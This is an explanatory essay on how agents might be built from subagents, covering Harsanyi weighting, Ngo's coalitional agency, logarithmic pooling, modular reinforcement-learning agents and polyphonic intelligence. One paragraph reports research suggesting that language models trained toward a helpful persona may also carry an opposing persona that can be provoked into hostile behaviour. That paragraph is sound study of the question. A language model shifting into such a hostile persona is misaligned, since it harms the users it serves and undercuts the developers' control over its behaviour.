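Expected utility theory already has an answer to how several agents should combine. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered a group whose members all maximise expected utility. He assumed that the group's own preferences also satisfy the axioms, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. He proved that the group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, plus a constant that makes no difference to its choices:

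U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

If the group also prefers whatever all its members prefer, it can choose positive weights.

Ngo thinks this is too rigid, and illustrates it with Alice and Bob, who each value cake linearly, so that a tenth cake is worth as much to them as the first. Suppose they merge into one agent that has ten cakes to hand out. If Alice gets x of them, the merged agent's utility is

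w_A · x + w_B · (10 − x) = 10w_B + (w_A − w_B) · x

Whichever of Alice and Bob has the larger weight gets all ten cakes. If the weights are equal, x drops out, and the merged agent is indifferent to who gets the cakes. It might split them evenly, but the smallest incentive would lead it to give them all to one person.

Alice and Bob could toss a fair coin for the cakes, which would give each an expected five. But a merged agent that preferred the toss to both of its possible results would violate independence. If it finds "all to Alice" and "all to Bob" equally good, then by independence they must still be equally good after each is mixed, at even odds, with "all to Bob". The first mixture is the coin toss and the second is just "all to Bob", so the toss is no better than giving Bob everything. If the merged agent preferred one of the results, the toss would rank between them.

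The economist Peter Diamond made much the same objection to Harsanyi in 1967. Ngo adds the practical worry that whoever loses the toss has a strong incentive to back out.

### Garrabrant on fairness

*The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* gives the standard objection to the independence axiom, which is that it conflicts with the seemingly rational choices people make in Allais's and Ellsberg's examples. Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematics of agents, rejects the axiom for a different reason. He thinks rational agents should be able to commit to fairness, and that fairness depends on what might have happened as well as what did happen.

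He proposes ranking options by a geometric average of the members' expected utilities. For two members with equal influence, this is

G(L) = √( EU₁(L) · EU₂(L) )

With the ten cakes, the product x(10 − x) is highest at x = 5, so the merged agent prefers an even split. If it had to give all the cakes to one person, it would prefer the coin toss, which scores √(5 · 5) = 5, to choosing either person outright, which scores 0.

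Garrabrant's main example is a married couple choosing where to live. She prefers Atlanta and he prefers Boston, by a wider margin. He also has an 80 per cent chance of a job offer in California, which he would like much more than either city and which she finds about as good as Boston. Suppose Atlanta is worth 6 to her and 2 to him, Boston 4 to each, and California 4 to her and 10 to him:

| Plan | Her expected utility | His expected utility | Product |
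|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Boston | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| California if he gets the offer, otherwise Atlanta | 4.4 | 8.4 | 36.96 |
| California if he gets the offer, otherwise Boston | 4 | 8.8 | 35.2 |

The couple would choose Boston if California were not a possibility. But since he already has a good chance of getting what he wants, they plan to move to Atlanta if the California offer doesn't come. This violates independence, because mixing each city with the same chance of California reverses the couple's preference between them.

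Garrabrant says the couple would refuse if a trader tried to exploit them by waiting until the offer fell through and then charging a penny to switch them to Boston, because Atlanta is her side of the bargain and he has had his chance. As with Thornley's rule against money pumps, they avoid a loss by letting their choice depend on the past.

Critics have answered that the couple could satisfy independence by describing the outcomes more fully. Moving to Atlanta after a fair chance of moving to California would then count as a different outcome from just moving to Atlanta. This works, but it weakens the axiom, because a detailed enough description can remove almost any violation. Another objection is that he could pay her to accept Boston, leaving both better off. Garrabrant agrees that the couple should maximise the sum of their utilities if they can transfer utility freely at a fixed rate,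 but assumes that they can't for such a large decision.

The example shows that a group can violate independence for an understandable reason without losing money. It is less clear that one person should give their own desires equal chances. Garrabrant thinks it makes sense for individuals to treat their different types of preference this way, but someone who doesn't care whether ambition and comfort are treated equally has no reason to agree.

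### Markets for beliefs, auctions for actions

Another problem with weighted sums, according to Ngo, is that someone has to know the members' utility functions, and usually the only way to find out is to ask. Bob could claim to value cake twice as much as he really does. Ngo therefore wants coalitions to use incentive-compatible procedures, in which members do best by taking part honestly. In a familiar example, Alice cuts a cake and Bob chooses a piece. If she doesn't know which piece he would take, she protects herself by cutting evenly.

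He also thinks the subagents should bargain over procedures instead of outcomes, because they can't foresee every decision they will face. They might put each subagent in charge of one type of decision, or let one choose which of the others to delegate to. One critic points out that incentive compatibility alone doesn't narrow the options much, because any procedure can be redesigned so that subagents report their preferences truthfully and it then applies whatever misreports they would otherwise have made.

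Ngo's own suggestion has separate mechanisms for beliefs, actions and values. For beliefs, he proposes a prediction market. Suppose one subagent thinks the chance of rain is 80 per cent, another thinks it is 40 per cent, and each has 50 tokens. They trade a ticket that pays one token if it rains. If each bets so as to maximise the expected logarithm of its wealth, the price settles at the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth, which is 0.6. If it then rains, the first subagent has

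50 × 0.8/0.6 ≈ 67 tokens

and the second has about 33. In the next market, the first subagent's opinion counts twice as much. Exaggerating wouldn't help a subagent too small to move the price, because it would only make bets that it expected to lose.

These wealth updates match what Bayes' rule gives for two hypotheses that start out equally likely. A market like this therefore makes the same forecasts as a single Bayesian who is unsure which subagent is right. The market also lets traders specialise, rather than needing an opinion on everything, and gives them a reason to correct inconsistencies. If the tickets for "rain" and "no rain" cost 0.6 and 0.5, a trader can sell both for 1.1 and pay out only 1.

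Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, similarly found that agents with different beliefs who share control of one machine should agree in advance to shift influence towards whoever predicts better. Ngo takes this as a sign that bargaining subagents would end up with something like a prediction market.

Markets work less well for choosing actions than for making predictions. A trader can profit by predicting any one part of a plan, but has to control every part to make the plan succeed. Suppose one subagent wants to spend Saturday on a tax return, which will turn out to be worth 6, and another wants to go hiking, which will turn out to be worth 8. If the agent picks the plan with the highest claimed value, both subagents will exaggerate.

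Ngo instead proposes an auction, based on work by Abram Demski and others, in which subagents bid for the right to carry out their plans and receive the resulting reward. If the tax subagent bids 9, it wins but loses 3 overall, so it has less to bid next time. Subagents should therefore never bid more than they expect to get back, though a reader of Ngo's proposal suggested that one might overbid for a while to mislead its rivals. The auction also needs a way to decide that the hike was worth 8.

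### Voting for values

A prediction market can't settle disagreements about values, because no later event shows whether a value was correct. Ngo would settle them by a vote, using a procedure from work on moral uncertainty. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops a 2006 suggestion by Nick Bostrom. In this approach, someone unsure which moral theory is right imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be right. She then does what the parliament decides.

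Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40 per cent credence to a theory that counts only human welfare and favours the pie, 30 per cent to one that also counts pigs but not clams and favours the linguine, and 10 per cent to one that counts all animals and favours the curry. The remaining 20 per cent goes to a rule against eating pork, which permits both the linguine and the curry. Kira would order the pie if she followed her most probable theory, and the linguine if she chose the dish most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably settle on the curry, because none of the delegates strongly objects to it.

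The favoured voting method gives each option a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. A random ballot does this by drawing a single vote to decide the outcome. Even a small party then has some chance of getting its way, so the others have a reason to offer it a compromise.

The woman with the job offers shows how such a deal would work. Suppose she has one delegate for security and one for craft. Job A is worth 10 for security and nothing for craft, job B is the reverse, and job C is worth 6 for each. If both delegates vote for their favourites, A and B each have an even chance, and both delegates expect 5. If they trade votes, so that both vote for C, they each get 6. The table gives the expected value for security first and then for craft:

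| | Craft votes for C | Craft votes for B |
|---|---|---|
| Security votes for C | 6, 6 | 3, 8 |
| Security votes for A | 8, 3 | 5, 5 |

The trade leaves both delegates better off, but each would do even better by breaking its promise, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the compromise needs enforcement. Newberry and Ord allow delegates to make deals without saying what enforces them. Ngo can't assume enforcement so easily, because he wants procedures that subagents have an incentive to follow.

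A parliament doesn't have to compare the strength of different values. If the security delegate's scores were all multiplied by ten, it would prefer 600 to an expected 500 and still accept the compromise, but an equally weighted sum would now choose job A. Similarly, a moral theory can't dominate the parliament just because it holds that killing an insect is as bad as killing a person.

Newberry and Ord also suggest that some kinds of parliament could choose compromises that no weighted sum would, such as a job C worth only 4 on each scale. But delegates who care about expected value would reject C here, because the random ballot already gives them an expected value of 5.

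A random ballot might also select an option that almost nobody supports. To prevent this, Newberry and Ord let the delegates bargain as if they believe a lottery will decide, but then choose the option with the most votes. Imaginary delegates can be ignorant of the actual rule, but subagents aware of their own situation, as Ngo's are, would presumably find out, and a majority would then have no reason to compromise.

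A parliament's choices can also be intransitive. Suppose three equally likely theories rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. If the parliament takes decisions one at a time, it can make a series of choices that every delegate likes less than some alternative. Making every decision at once avoids this, but nobody could work out the answer.

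Ngo likes the random ballot because it encourages bargaining and produces a probability distribution over outcomes, which the agent can compare with the likely results of a plan. It is also not subject to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no deterministic voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. He acknowledges that it rewards threats, since a subagent can start from an extreme position to win concessions.

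Ngo's coalitional agency hypothesis is that expected utility maximisers who bargained over how to make decisions would often end up with something like this combination of market, auction and vote. The resulting agent's beliefs would be the market's prices, and its goals would be the result of the vote. Ngo has not proved this. He describes the auction as a hunch and calls the work as a whole "vague and tentative".

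### Would the coalition become a single optimiser?

One objection is that an efficient coalition would become the kind of agent that Ngo wants to replace. Each way of merging Alice and Bob gives a pair of expected utilities, one for each of them. If another merger would be better for both, they should choose it, so they will end up on the efficient frontier, where neither can gain without the other losing. If they can also toss coins between mergers, the set of possible pairs is convex. Through any point on the frontier of a convex set, one can draw a straight line with the whole set on one side. The slope of that line gives a pair of weights, and the chosen merger maximises the weighted sum of the two expected utilities. Wentworth and Lorell's contract between subagents relies on the same mathematics.

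On this view, the trouble with the cakes comes from linear utility, which makes the frontier flat. Suppose Alice gets x of the ten cakes, her utility is √x and Bob's is √(10 − x), so that each extra cake adds less than the one before. With equal weights, the merged agent gives them five cakes each. If Alice's weight is twice Bob's, she gets eight and he gets two. Every split corresponds to some pair of weights, and nobody needs to toss a coin. On a flat frontier, Alice and Bob might still toss a coin to decide whose utility function the merged agent will adopt, but after that the agent would be an ordinary optimiser.

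Even with linear utilities, indifference can benefit both Alice and Bob. Suppose that on half the days their ingredients would make 12 cakes to Alice's taste or 10 to Bob's, and on the other days the numbers are reversed. If they split the ingredients equally every day, each averages 5.5 cakes. If they always make only the kind that yields more cakes that day, each averages 6.

Ngo accepted these points about ideal bargaining but replied that they fail when the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. Each side has an incentive to deceive during the negotiations. Alice, for example, might overstate how hard it is to make cakes for her, presumably to get a larger weight. Once the agent exists, anyone who realises that they will get no more cake has a reason to abandon the deal. Outsiders can also exploit the agent's indifference. For example, an ally of Alice's could divert Bob's resources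 to her by offering the agent cheap pies on condition that she eats them.

The argument about outsiders is the weakest of these, because it depends on the flat frontier. With the square-root utilities and equal weights, a 1 per cent discount on Alice's cakes would raise her share only from 5 to about 5.08. Deception is a more serious problem. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each privately know how much an item is worth to them, and either might value it more, no voluntary procedure can guarantee a sale whenever one would benefit both, unless an outsider subsidises it. So subagents that can hide what they want may be unable to reach the efficient frontier.

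The objection does show that a coalition with shared beliefs, no secrets and enforceable agreements has no reason not to be a single optimiser. If its members have different beliefs, Critch's result already implies that their weights should change as evidence comes in. Ngo has shown that those three conditions are demanding, but he has not shown that subagents that cannot meet them would choose his procedure. Much depends on whether the parts of one mind or machine can keep secrets from each other, as two people can.

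### Does an agent need subagents?

Another critic argued that a coalition is unnecessary because a single agent can consult others. It could work out what a group of real or imagined agents would endorse and then do it, without those agents being parts of it. It could also choose whom to listen to, whereas a coalition's structure would determine this.

Ngo compared this to saying that economists don't need the concept of a company because individuals could sign separate contracts with each other. They could, but a workplace is easier to understand through its personnel policy than through thousands of separate contracts. He expects that agents that listen to each other will usually form clusters, and that deciding what counts as one agent already means picking out a cluster. The critic replied that companies may be useful units, but nobody would define individuals as companies or deny that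 individuals can act. This seems right, because Ngo's comparison supports the claim that some agents are usefully described as coalitions, which is weaker than the claim that all agents are coalitions.

The stronger claim has clear counterexamples. A simple chess program searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions with a fixed formula, and has no subagents in any useful sense. A program that approximates AIXI has learned several simple games from scratch while keeping its beliefs separate from its reward. Ngo allows that his hierarchy stops at subagents with very simple tasks, such as picking up a cup within the next second, which could have ordinary utility functions. He also accepts that coalitions and AIXI-like agents would behave alike if both could plan perfectly. When planning is imperfect, he thinks an agent benefits if one part can veto another's clever plan,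 even without understanding the reasoning behind it, because such plans usually fail.

The critic who raised the chess example also pointed to the Portuguese man o' war, which looks like a jellyfish but is a colony of small animals with specialised jobs. They depend on each other so completely that the colony acts like a single animal. He expects the same of any successful coalition, because selection or training would turn its members into parts that serve one purpose. Ngo replied that countries sometimes become dictatorships too, but tend to lose out to countries that don't. Neither analogy settles what happens inside a mind, and experiments with divided learning systems are more direct evidence.

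### A formal model of subagents

The main formal progress so far is a model by Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. As in active inference, each subagent is a probability distribution over outcomes that is high where it wants to end up, and its utility for an outcome is the logarithm of that probability. The whole agent multiplies its subagents' probabilities together, after raising each to the power of a fixed weight β:

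P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ · P₂(o)^β₂ · … · Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z

The weights add up to 1, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 too. This way of combining probabilities is called logarithmic pooling. A subagent benefits from joining if its expected utility is higher when the whole agent acts than when the subagent acts alone.

Suppose two subagents both want to spend the evening walking, but disagree about the next best thing:

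| Outcome | Subagent 1 | Subagent 2 | Logarithmic pool | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 90% | 90% | 91.8% | 90% |
| Reading | 8% | 2% | 4.1% | 5% |
| Cooking | 2% | 8% | 4.1% | 5% |

Subagent 1 alone has an expected utility of −0.375. The logarithmic pool raises this to −0.360 because the higher chance of a walk outweighs the lower chance of reading. By symmetry, subagent 2 gains the same amount. A simple average would lower both expected utilities to −0.417.

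Lee and colleagues prove that a simple average of the subagents' probabilities can never benefit one subagent without harming another. They compare it to random dictatorship, in which the agent picks one subagent at random and lets it decide, as in a random ballot without bargaining. Logarithmic pooling can benefit every subagent only if there are at least three possible outcomes, because with two, moving probability towards one outcome always takes it from the other. Even with three or more, some groups of subagents can't all benefit, whatever their weights.

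This makes part of Ngo's idea precise, but it leaves out bargaining, lying and broken promises, the features that were supposed to distinguish coalitions from optimisers. The pooled agent's utility is also a weighted sum of its subagents' utilities, the form that Ngo found too rigid in the cake example. However, the pooled agent chooses outcomes at random, in proportion to the pooled probabilities, instead of always taking the best one.

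Lee and colleagues also apply the model to language models, which some people find easier to provoke into hostile behaviour after training has made them helpful. They prove that if developers give more weight to a helpful persona but keep the language model's overall behaviour nearly unchanged, the language model must also give less weight to similar personas or more weight to an opposing one. They present this result as a theoretical baseline and don't claim to have found such personas inside any particular system.

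Two of their other results count against a simple version of the scale-free idea. A subagent may benefit from joining a group even though one of its own parts is worse off, so harmony at one level doesn't guarantee harmony at the level below. Any agent in their model can also be split into any number of different subagents that combine to produce the same behaviour, so someone who knew the probability of everything an agent might do still couldn't tell which subagents it had, or whether it had any.

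## Learning systems with several objectives or hypotheses

Engineers can't directly count the subagents in a person's mind, but they can build a learning system from separate parts and test whether it does better than an undivided one. Most of this work concerns goals. An agent has several needs, and each part of it learns to meet one. A newer proposal applies the same idea to beliefs, with the agent keeping several explanations of what it observes and never settling on one.

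### One reward or several

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver and three colleagues argued that maximising a single reward in a rich environment could produce every ability we associate with intelligence. One of their examples is a squirrel rewarded only for avoiding hunger. To do this well, it has to recognise nuts, plan where to bury them, remember where they are, and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. They treated learning with several objectives as a special case that a good enough reward maximiser would handle.

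Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They accepted that maximising reward might explain intelligence, but denied that the reward could be a single number, or scalar. They argued that a single number doesn't account for some features of animal intelligence, and that a powerful AI system that maximised one would carry unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour.

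There is also a practical argument for using several rewards, which is that priorities change. Suppose a delivery robot can take a route that uses 10 minutes and 6 units of energy, or one that uses 15 minutes and 3 units. If a minute matters as much as a unit of energy, the routes total 16 and 18, and the robot should take the faster one because its total is lower. If the battery runs low and energy matters three times as much, the totals become 28 and 24, so the robot should take the slower one. A robot that had learned time and energy separately could switch at once, but one that had learned only the original totals would have to learn again. Defenders of a single reward can answer that the robot should treat its battery level as part of its situation and learn from the start that energy matters more when the battery is low, which works if the designers foresaw the change.

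Weighted sums can also rule out compromises, such as the job offer that scored only 4 for both security and craft. But a single reward can favour the compromise if the designer sets it to the lower of each job's two scores. The example is therefore an objection to weighted sums, not to single rewards in general.

Engineers have since found ways to delay combining objectives. When Meta trained Llama 2, a language model released in 2023, it used one model to score answers for helpfulness and another to score them for safety. The reward was the safety score if the prompt looked risky or the answer's safety score was below 0.15, and otherwise the helpfulness score. In the same year, Alexandre Ramé and colleagues trained separate copies of a model on different rewards and then averaged the copies' parameters. They could get different trade-offs without further training by changing the proportions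 in the average. Both methods eventually combine the objectives, either in one number per answer or in one set of parameters, so much of the dispute over design is about how late to combine them.

### A learner for each need

In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) built an agent that combines its needs only when it chooses an action. Their task imitates homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its temperature, water and blood sugar near certain levels. The agent moves around a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different corner, and has an internal level, or "stat", for each resource. Each stat starts at 0.5, has an ideal level of 5, and falls by 0.004 per step. It rises when the agent moves onto a square that contains the matching resource.

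An agent that stays in the food corner gets plenty of food, but its other stats run down. A stat at its ideal level falls to zero in 1,250 steps. The agent sees only its own stats and the nine squares around it, and it has a single run of 30,000 steps, so it has to learn while its stats are falling. Dulberg and colleagues scored each agent by the average distance of its stats from their ideal levels during the second half of the run.

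Their monolithic agent was a single neural network with a single reward. At each step the reward was the reduction in an overall drive:

D = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)

where dᵢ is the distance of stat i from its ideal level. The fourth powers make the largest need count for most. If the agent is 3 units short of food and 1 unit short of water, a unit of food lowers D by about 4.93, while a unit of water lowers it by only 0.06.

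The modular agent had four smaller networks, one for each stat. Each network received the same information as the monolithic agent, but its reward depended only on its own stat, with a drive of dᵢ². It learned to estimate Qᵢ(a), the long-run value of each action a for that stat. The agent then added up the estimates and took the action with the highest total:

a* = argmax over a of Σᵢ Qᵢ(a)

Suppose the food network assigns a value of 5 to going north and 3 to going east, while the water network assigns them 0 and 4. The agent goes east because the values for east add up to 7 and those for north add up to 5. The review article *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes such networks as subagents that learn independently and compete only when the agent selects an action.

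Both agents had about 1.09 million trainable parameters. Dulberg and colleagues tuned the monolithic agent first, including its discount factor, and then gave the modular agent the same settings. The tuning should therefore have favoured the monolithic agent, if it favoured either.

One experiment varied how much the agents explored at random. The monolithic and modular agents both started by choosing every action at random, then reduced the share of random actions to 1 per cent over a set number of steps. The monolithic agent did better when this period was longer, up to 10,000 steps. The length hardly mattered for the modular agent, which did at least as well as the best monolithic agents even when the period lasted a single step.

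In another experiment, the researchers fixed one stat at 20, far above anything the agents had met before, for the second half of the run. The monolithic agent's other three stats drifted from their ideal levels and did not clearly recover, while the modular agent kept its other stats steady. Each result is an average over 50 training runs.

A longer study by the same group, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), simulated a wider range of environments. The modular agents again explored without extra randomness and coped better than monolithic agents when the environment changed. They also maintained their stats better as the number of competing needs grew.

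### Conflict, exploration or the reward formula

Dulberg and colleagues suggest that conflict between the modules works as a form of exploration. When water is low, the agent moves across the grid using the water network's estimates, and the food network learns from whatever the agent meets on the way. Exploiting existing knowledge about water is therefore also a way of exploring for food. The first experiment fits this explanation, because random exploration helped the monolithic agent but made little difference to the modular one.

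Dulberg and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and a further experiment could test it. Their monolithic agent can learn from actions it didn't choose, so one could train it on a recording of everything the modular agent did. If it then performed as well as the modular agent, the modular agent's advantage would come from better exploration. If it still did worse, the separate networks would have some other benefit.

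Splitting an agent into modules probably makes learning easier. If each of four stats can be at ten levels, a monolithic agent may have to learn to handle 10,000 combinations, while the food network only has to handle ten levels of food. The 2023 study attributes the modular agents' robustness, and their success with many needs, to both exploration and this kind of efficiency. Modules could make learning more efficient even if they never disagreed.

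*Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* offers some evidence, from a task with a single goal, that a modular structure can be useful without conflict between modules. Agents steer towards a target while estimating their own position, which they can predict from their movements or judge from what they observe. Agents with separate modules learned which source was more reliable, and coped better than undivided agents when the experimenters changed how the controls worked or pushed the agents off course. The undivided agents still did worse in these conditions after 100,000 further training trials, ten times the usual number.

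The result with the fixed stat has another possible explanation, which is the reward formula. Suppose that food is 0.5 below its ideal level and everything else is exactly right. Recovering 0.1 of food normally earns the monolithic agent 0.5² − 0.4² = 0.09. When the fourth stat is stuck at 20, however, it is 15 above its ideal level, and the same recovery earns

√(15⁴ + 0.5⁴) − √(15⁴ + 0.4⁴) ≈ 0.00008

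The monolithic agent's reward for looking after its other needs has shrunk about a thousandfold, while the food network in the modular agent still gets a reward of 0.09. A monolithic agent whose drive was d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + d₄², without the square root, wouldn't have this problem. The 2022 experiments didn't include one, so they can't show how much of the modular agent's robustness comes from having separate learners and how much from not having the square root.

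Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars showed in 2003 that adding up separate estimates can also be misleading if each module learns as though it will control every later action, as Dulberg's networks do. Suppose an agent can go either to a crossroads, from which it can reach 10 units of food or 10 units of water but not both, or to a meadow with 6 units of each. The food and water networks each give the crossroads a value of 10, for a total of 20, against 12 for the meadow. The agent goes to the crossroads and gets only 10. Russell and Zimdars also showed that if each module instead learns the value of actions given what the whole agent will actually do next, the agent converges on the best policy for the sum of the rewards. It is then an ordinary optimising agent that estimates the value of each reward separately.

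### Why a brain might contain conflicting parts

In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, Livnat and Pippenger (2006) analyzed decision-making structures mathematically and found that, given natural physiological limits, the best possible system can consist of "selfish" agents in conflict with one another, even if the whole system has a single purpose. Internal conflict is therefore not necessarily wasteful from an evolutionary point of view, even though an animal torn between two actions might lose time or do neither well.

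Limited capacity could make parts of a brain behave as if they had conflicting goals. Suppose a brain has room for only two simple parts, one that detects only food and one that detects only predators. The food part always pushes the animal towards food, the predator part always pushes it away from danger, and the stronger push wins. If a predator is sitting next to the food, the two parts push in opposite directions, each as if it had a narrow goal of its own. A brain with unlimited capacity could use a single part that weighs both facts, but this brain doesn't have room for one.

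Livnat and Pippenger conclude that conflict can arise within a group even when natural selection acts only on the group as a whole. This supports the idea that minds have parts with different goals. It also weakens an argument for pluralist models, because if an optimal brain can contain conflicting parts, finding such parts in an animal doesn't show that the animal as a whole lacks a single purpose.

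Bisin and Iantchev (2010), in *Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures*, reach a similar result from a different starting point, harmful mutations. They compare a unitary brain, in which every module is connected to every other, with a hierarchy of three modules. In the hierarchy, two advisory modules each recommend an action, and the third carries out whichever recommendation is closer to its own reference action.

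Suppose the best action for a squirrel is to bury 10 nuts a day. One adviser recommends 10, but the other has a mutation and recommends 14. The third module, which has also mutated, carries out the recommendation closer to its own reference of 11, so the squirrel still buries 10 nuts despite two mutations. If the third module's reference had drifted to 13, the squirrel would have buried 14. Every mutation changes behaviour in the unitary brain, whereas in the hierarchy the number of mutations that affect behaviour is never more than the number in the module with the most mutations.

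Bisin and Iantchev prove that in a stable environment, a population with hierarchical brains eventually grows faster than one with unitary brains, even if both kinds of brain use the same amount of energy. Many of the animals have internal conflicts, but nearly all behave alike. In this model, the hierarchy's advantage comes from having a spare adviser rather than from conflict, which is a sign that one of the two advisers has broken down.

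Unitary brains may respond more precisely to changes in the environment, but they may also use more energy, and the hierarchy does better as long as its precision is above a certain level. Conflict becomes useful in itself when the environment changes in ways the animals can't detect, because animals with conflicting advisers behave differently from one another. This is a form of bet-hedging, like that of the animals that nest in a valley or on a plateau. The model again measures success by the growth rate of the population.

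### Polyphonic intelligence

An agent can have several hypotheses as well as several objectives. In *Polyphonic Intelligence*, named after music that combines independent melodies, Shaw (2026) proposes that an intelligent system should keep several lines of reasoning going and coordinate them without letting any one dominate. Shaw objects to the assumption that such a system should reduce its uncertainty until one explanation is left. Many problems have several explanations that fit the data equally well, and a system that commits to one too early may cope badly when circumstances change.

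He calls each line of reasoning a voice. A voice has its own belief q_k(x) about the hidden state x of the world, and may have its own assumptions or planning horizon. Its free energy F_k, the same quantity as in active inference, is lower the better its belief fits the observations and its model. Shaw combines K voices in a "polyphonic free energy":

F_poly = Σ_k π_k F_k + Σ_{i<j} λ_ij C(q_i, q_j)

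The first sum is the weighted average of the voices' free energies, where π_k is the weight of voice k and the weights add up to 1. The second sum runs over all pairs of voices. C(q_i, q_j) is a penalty for incompatibility between two voices, and the coupling λ_ij multiplies that penalty. If two voices have free energies of 2 and 3 and weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the first sum is 2.4. If the penalty between them is 1 and the coupling is 0.5, F_poly is 2.9.

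The penalty can apply to the voices' predictions rather than their explanations. Suppose an agent observes the number 4 and knows that it is the square of a hidden number. One voice estimates that the hidden number is 2 and the other that it is −2, so both predict an observation of 4. If the penalty C is the squared difference between their predictions, it is zero and pushes neither estimate to change. If C were instead the squared difference between their estimates, it would be 4² = 16 and would pull both estimates towards zero, which does not explain the observation.

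In Shaw's first example, the hidden state has two dimensions and the data favour two separate regions, so the likelihood has two peaks. Shaw starts four voices and lets each reduce its own free energy, with soft coupling between their predictions. Some voices settle at one peak and some at the other, and both peaks stay occupied to the end. Voices are highly compatible with others at the same peak but only weakly linked to those at the other peak. Small differences in free energy between the voices don't cause any of them to lose all its weight.

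The second example resembles the video game Pong. An agent moves a paddle up and down to follow a ball. Its voices differ in how far ahead they plan, how heavily they penalize effort, and how they expect the ball to move. Each proposes a movement, and the agent combines the proposals according to the voices' weights. Partway through, the ball's velocity reverses without warning. The weights shift gradually towards the voices whose assumptions suit the new motion, though the others keep some influence. The paddle keeps tracking the ball coherently.

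Blending movements is reasonable in this game because the paddle can take any position between two proposed ones. It would be dangerous for a driver who could avoid an obstacle by steering left or right, since the average of the two is straight ahead. Shaw also gives a version in which the voices jointly score whole plans and the agent chooses one at random, with better-scoring plans more likely. With that version, the driver could go left or right, but would be choosing by a single combined score.

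### How it differs from averaging over models

Machine-learning researchers already use many models together. An ensemble is a group of models whose predictions are averaged or put to a vote. In Bayesian model averaging, each model's weight is the probability that it is correct. As evidence accumulates, nearly all the weight usually goes to one model. Shaw regards such a collapse as a failure, and one of his update rules prevents it:

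ℓ_k(t) = ρ · ℓ_k(t − 1) − F_k(t)

π_k(t) = ε/K + (1 − ε) · exp(s · ℓ_k(t)) / Σⱼ exp(s · ℓⱼ(t))

ℓ_k is a running record of how well voice k has done. Because ρ is less than 1, older evidence counts for less, and s sets how strongly the weights respond to the record. The term ε/K gives every voice a minimum weight. With four voices and ε = 0.2, every weight stays between 0.05 and 0.85.

Suppose there are two voices and one has a free energy lower by 0.1 at every observation. The table compares the weight of the worse voice under Shaw's rule, with ρ = 0.9, s = 1 and ε = 0.2, with its weight in Bayesian model averaging, if the difference in free energy equals the difference in log probability:

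| Number of observations | Weight in Bayesian model averaging | Weight under Shaw's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% | 37% |
| 100 | 0.005% | 32% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 32% |

If the world then changed to suit the worse voice, the Bayesian would need a great deal of evidence to restore that voice's weight, while Shaw's agent would already be giving it about a third of the weight. Shaw's agent would go on doing so even if the world never changed. Shaw also allows a voice more influence over action than its record justifies. An agent could set each voice's influence halfway between its weight and an equal share. With four voices, one with a weight of 0.05 would then have an influence of 0.15.

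The contrast with Bayesian reasoning is smaller than the table suggests. Bayesian model averaging assumes that one model is correct the whole time, but a Bayesian can drop that assumption. Suppose a Bayesian thinks there is a 5 per cent chance at each step that the world will switch from one model to the other. However strong the evidence for the first model, the second will always have at least a 5 per cent probability at the next step. A Bayesian agent can therefore have good reason to keep giving some probability to unlikely hypotheses. Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth published a similar rule in 1998 for following the best of several forecasters when the best one changes.

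The coupling between voices is a clearer difference, since the members of an ensemble usually don't adjust to one another. But Shaw concedes that his system may come close to a weighted ensemble if the coupling is weak or the weights change slowly. He suggests telling them apart by their behaviour over time, for instance by whether several stable arrangements of voices persist.

Neither example shows that polyphony improves performance. Shaw offers them as proofs of principle and reports no comparison of accuracy or speed with other methods. A fair test of the Pong agent would compare it with a single-model agent that can detect a change in the ball's motion, and count how many balls each one missed. Both agents would need the same computing power, because extra voices require more computation. The number of pairs to coordinate rises from six with four voices to 190 with twenty. Shaw acknowledges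 this, and suggests coupling only some of the pairs or activating voices only when a task needs them. He also warns that voices may drift apart if the coupling is too weak and merge if it is too strong, and nobody has yet determined the limits. He thinks a single model is often better for stable, well-defined problems.

### Viability and the combined objective

F_poly is a single number for the whole system, so it seems to bring back the global objective that Shaw wanted to do without. Shaw replies that F_poly has no unique optimum for the system to converge on. It defines a region of arrangements in which the voices can coexist, and the system may move within it as voices align, separate and change weight.

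This answer is only partly convincing, because many ordinary optimisation problems have more than one solution. For example, the merged agent with equal weights for Alice and Bob was indifferent between all divisions of the cakes but was still an optimiser.

F_poly also doesn't keep every voice active by itself. The weights appear only in the average Σ π_k F_k, which is lowest when the voice with the lowest free energy has all the weight. An agent that chose its weights to minimise F_poly would therefore give every other voice zero weight. With free energies of 2 and 3, for example, giving the first voice all the weight lowers the average from 2.4 to 2. A separate rule prevents this by guaranteeing each voice a minimum weight.

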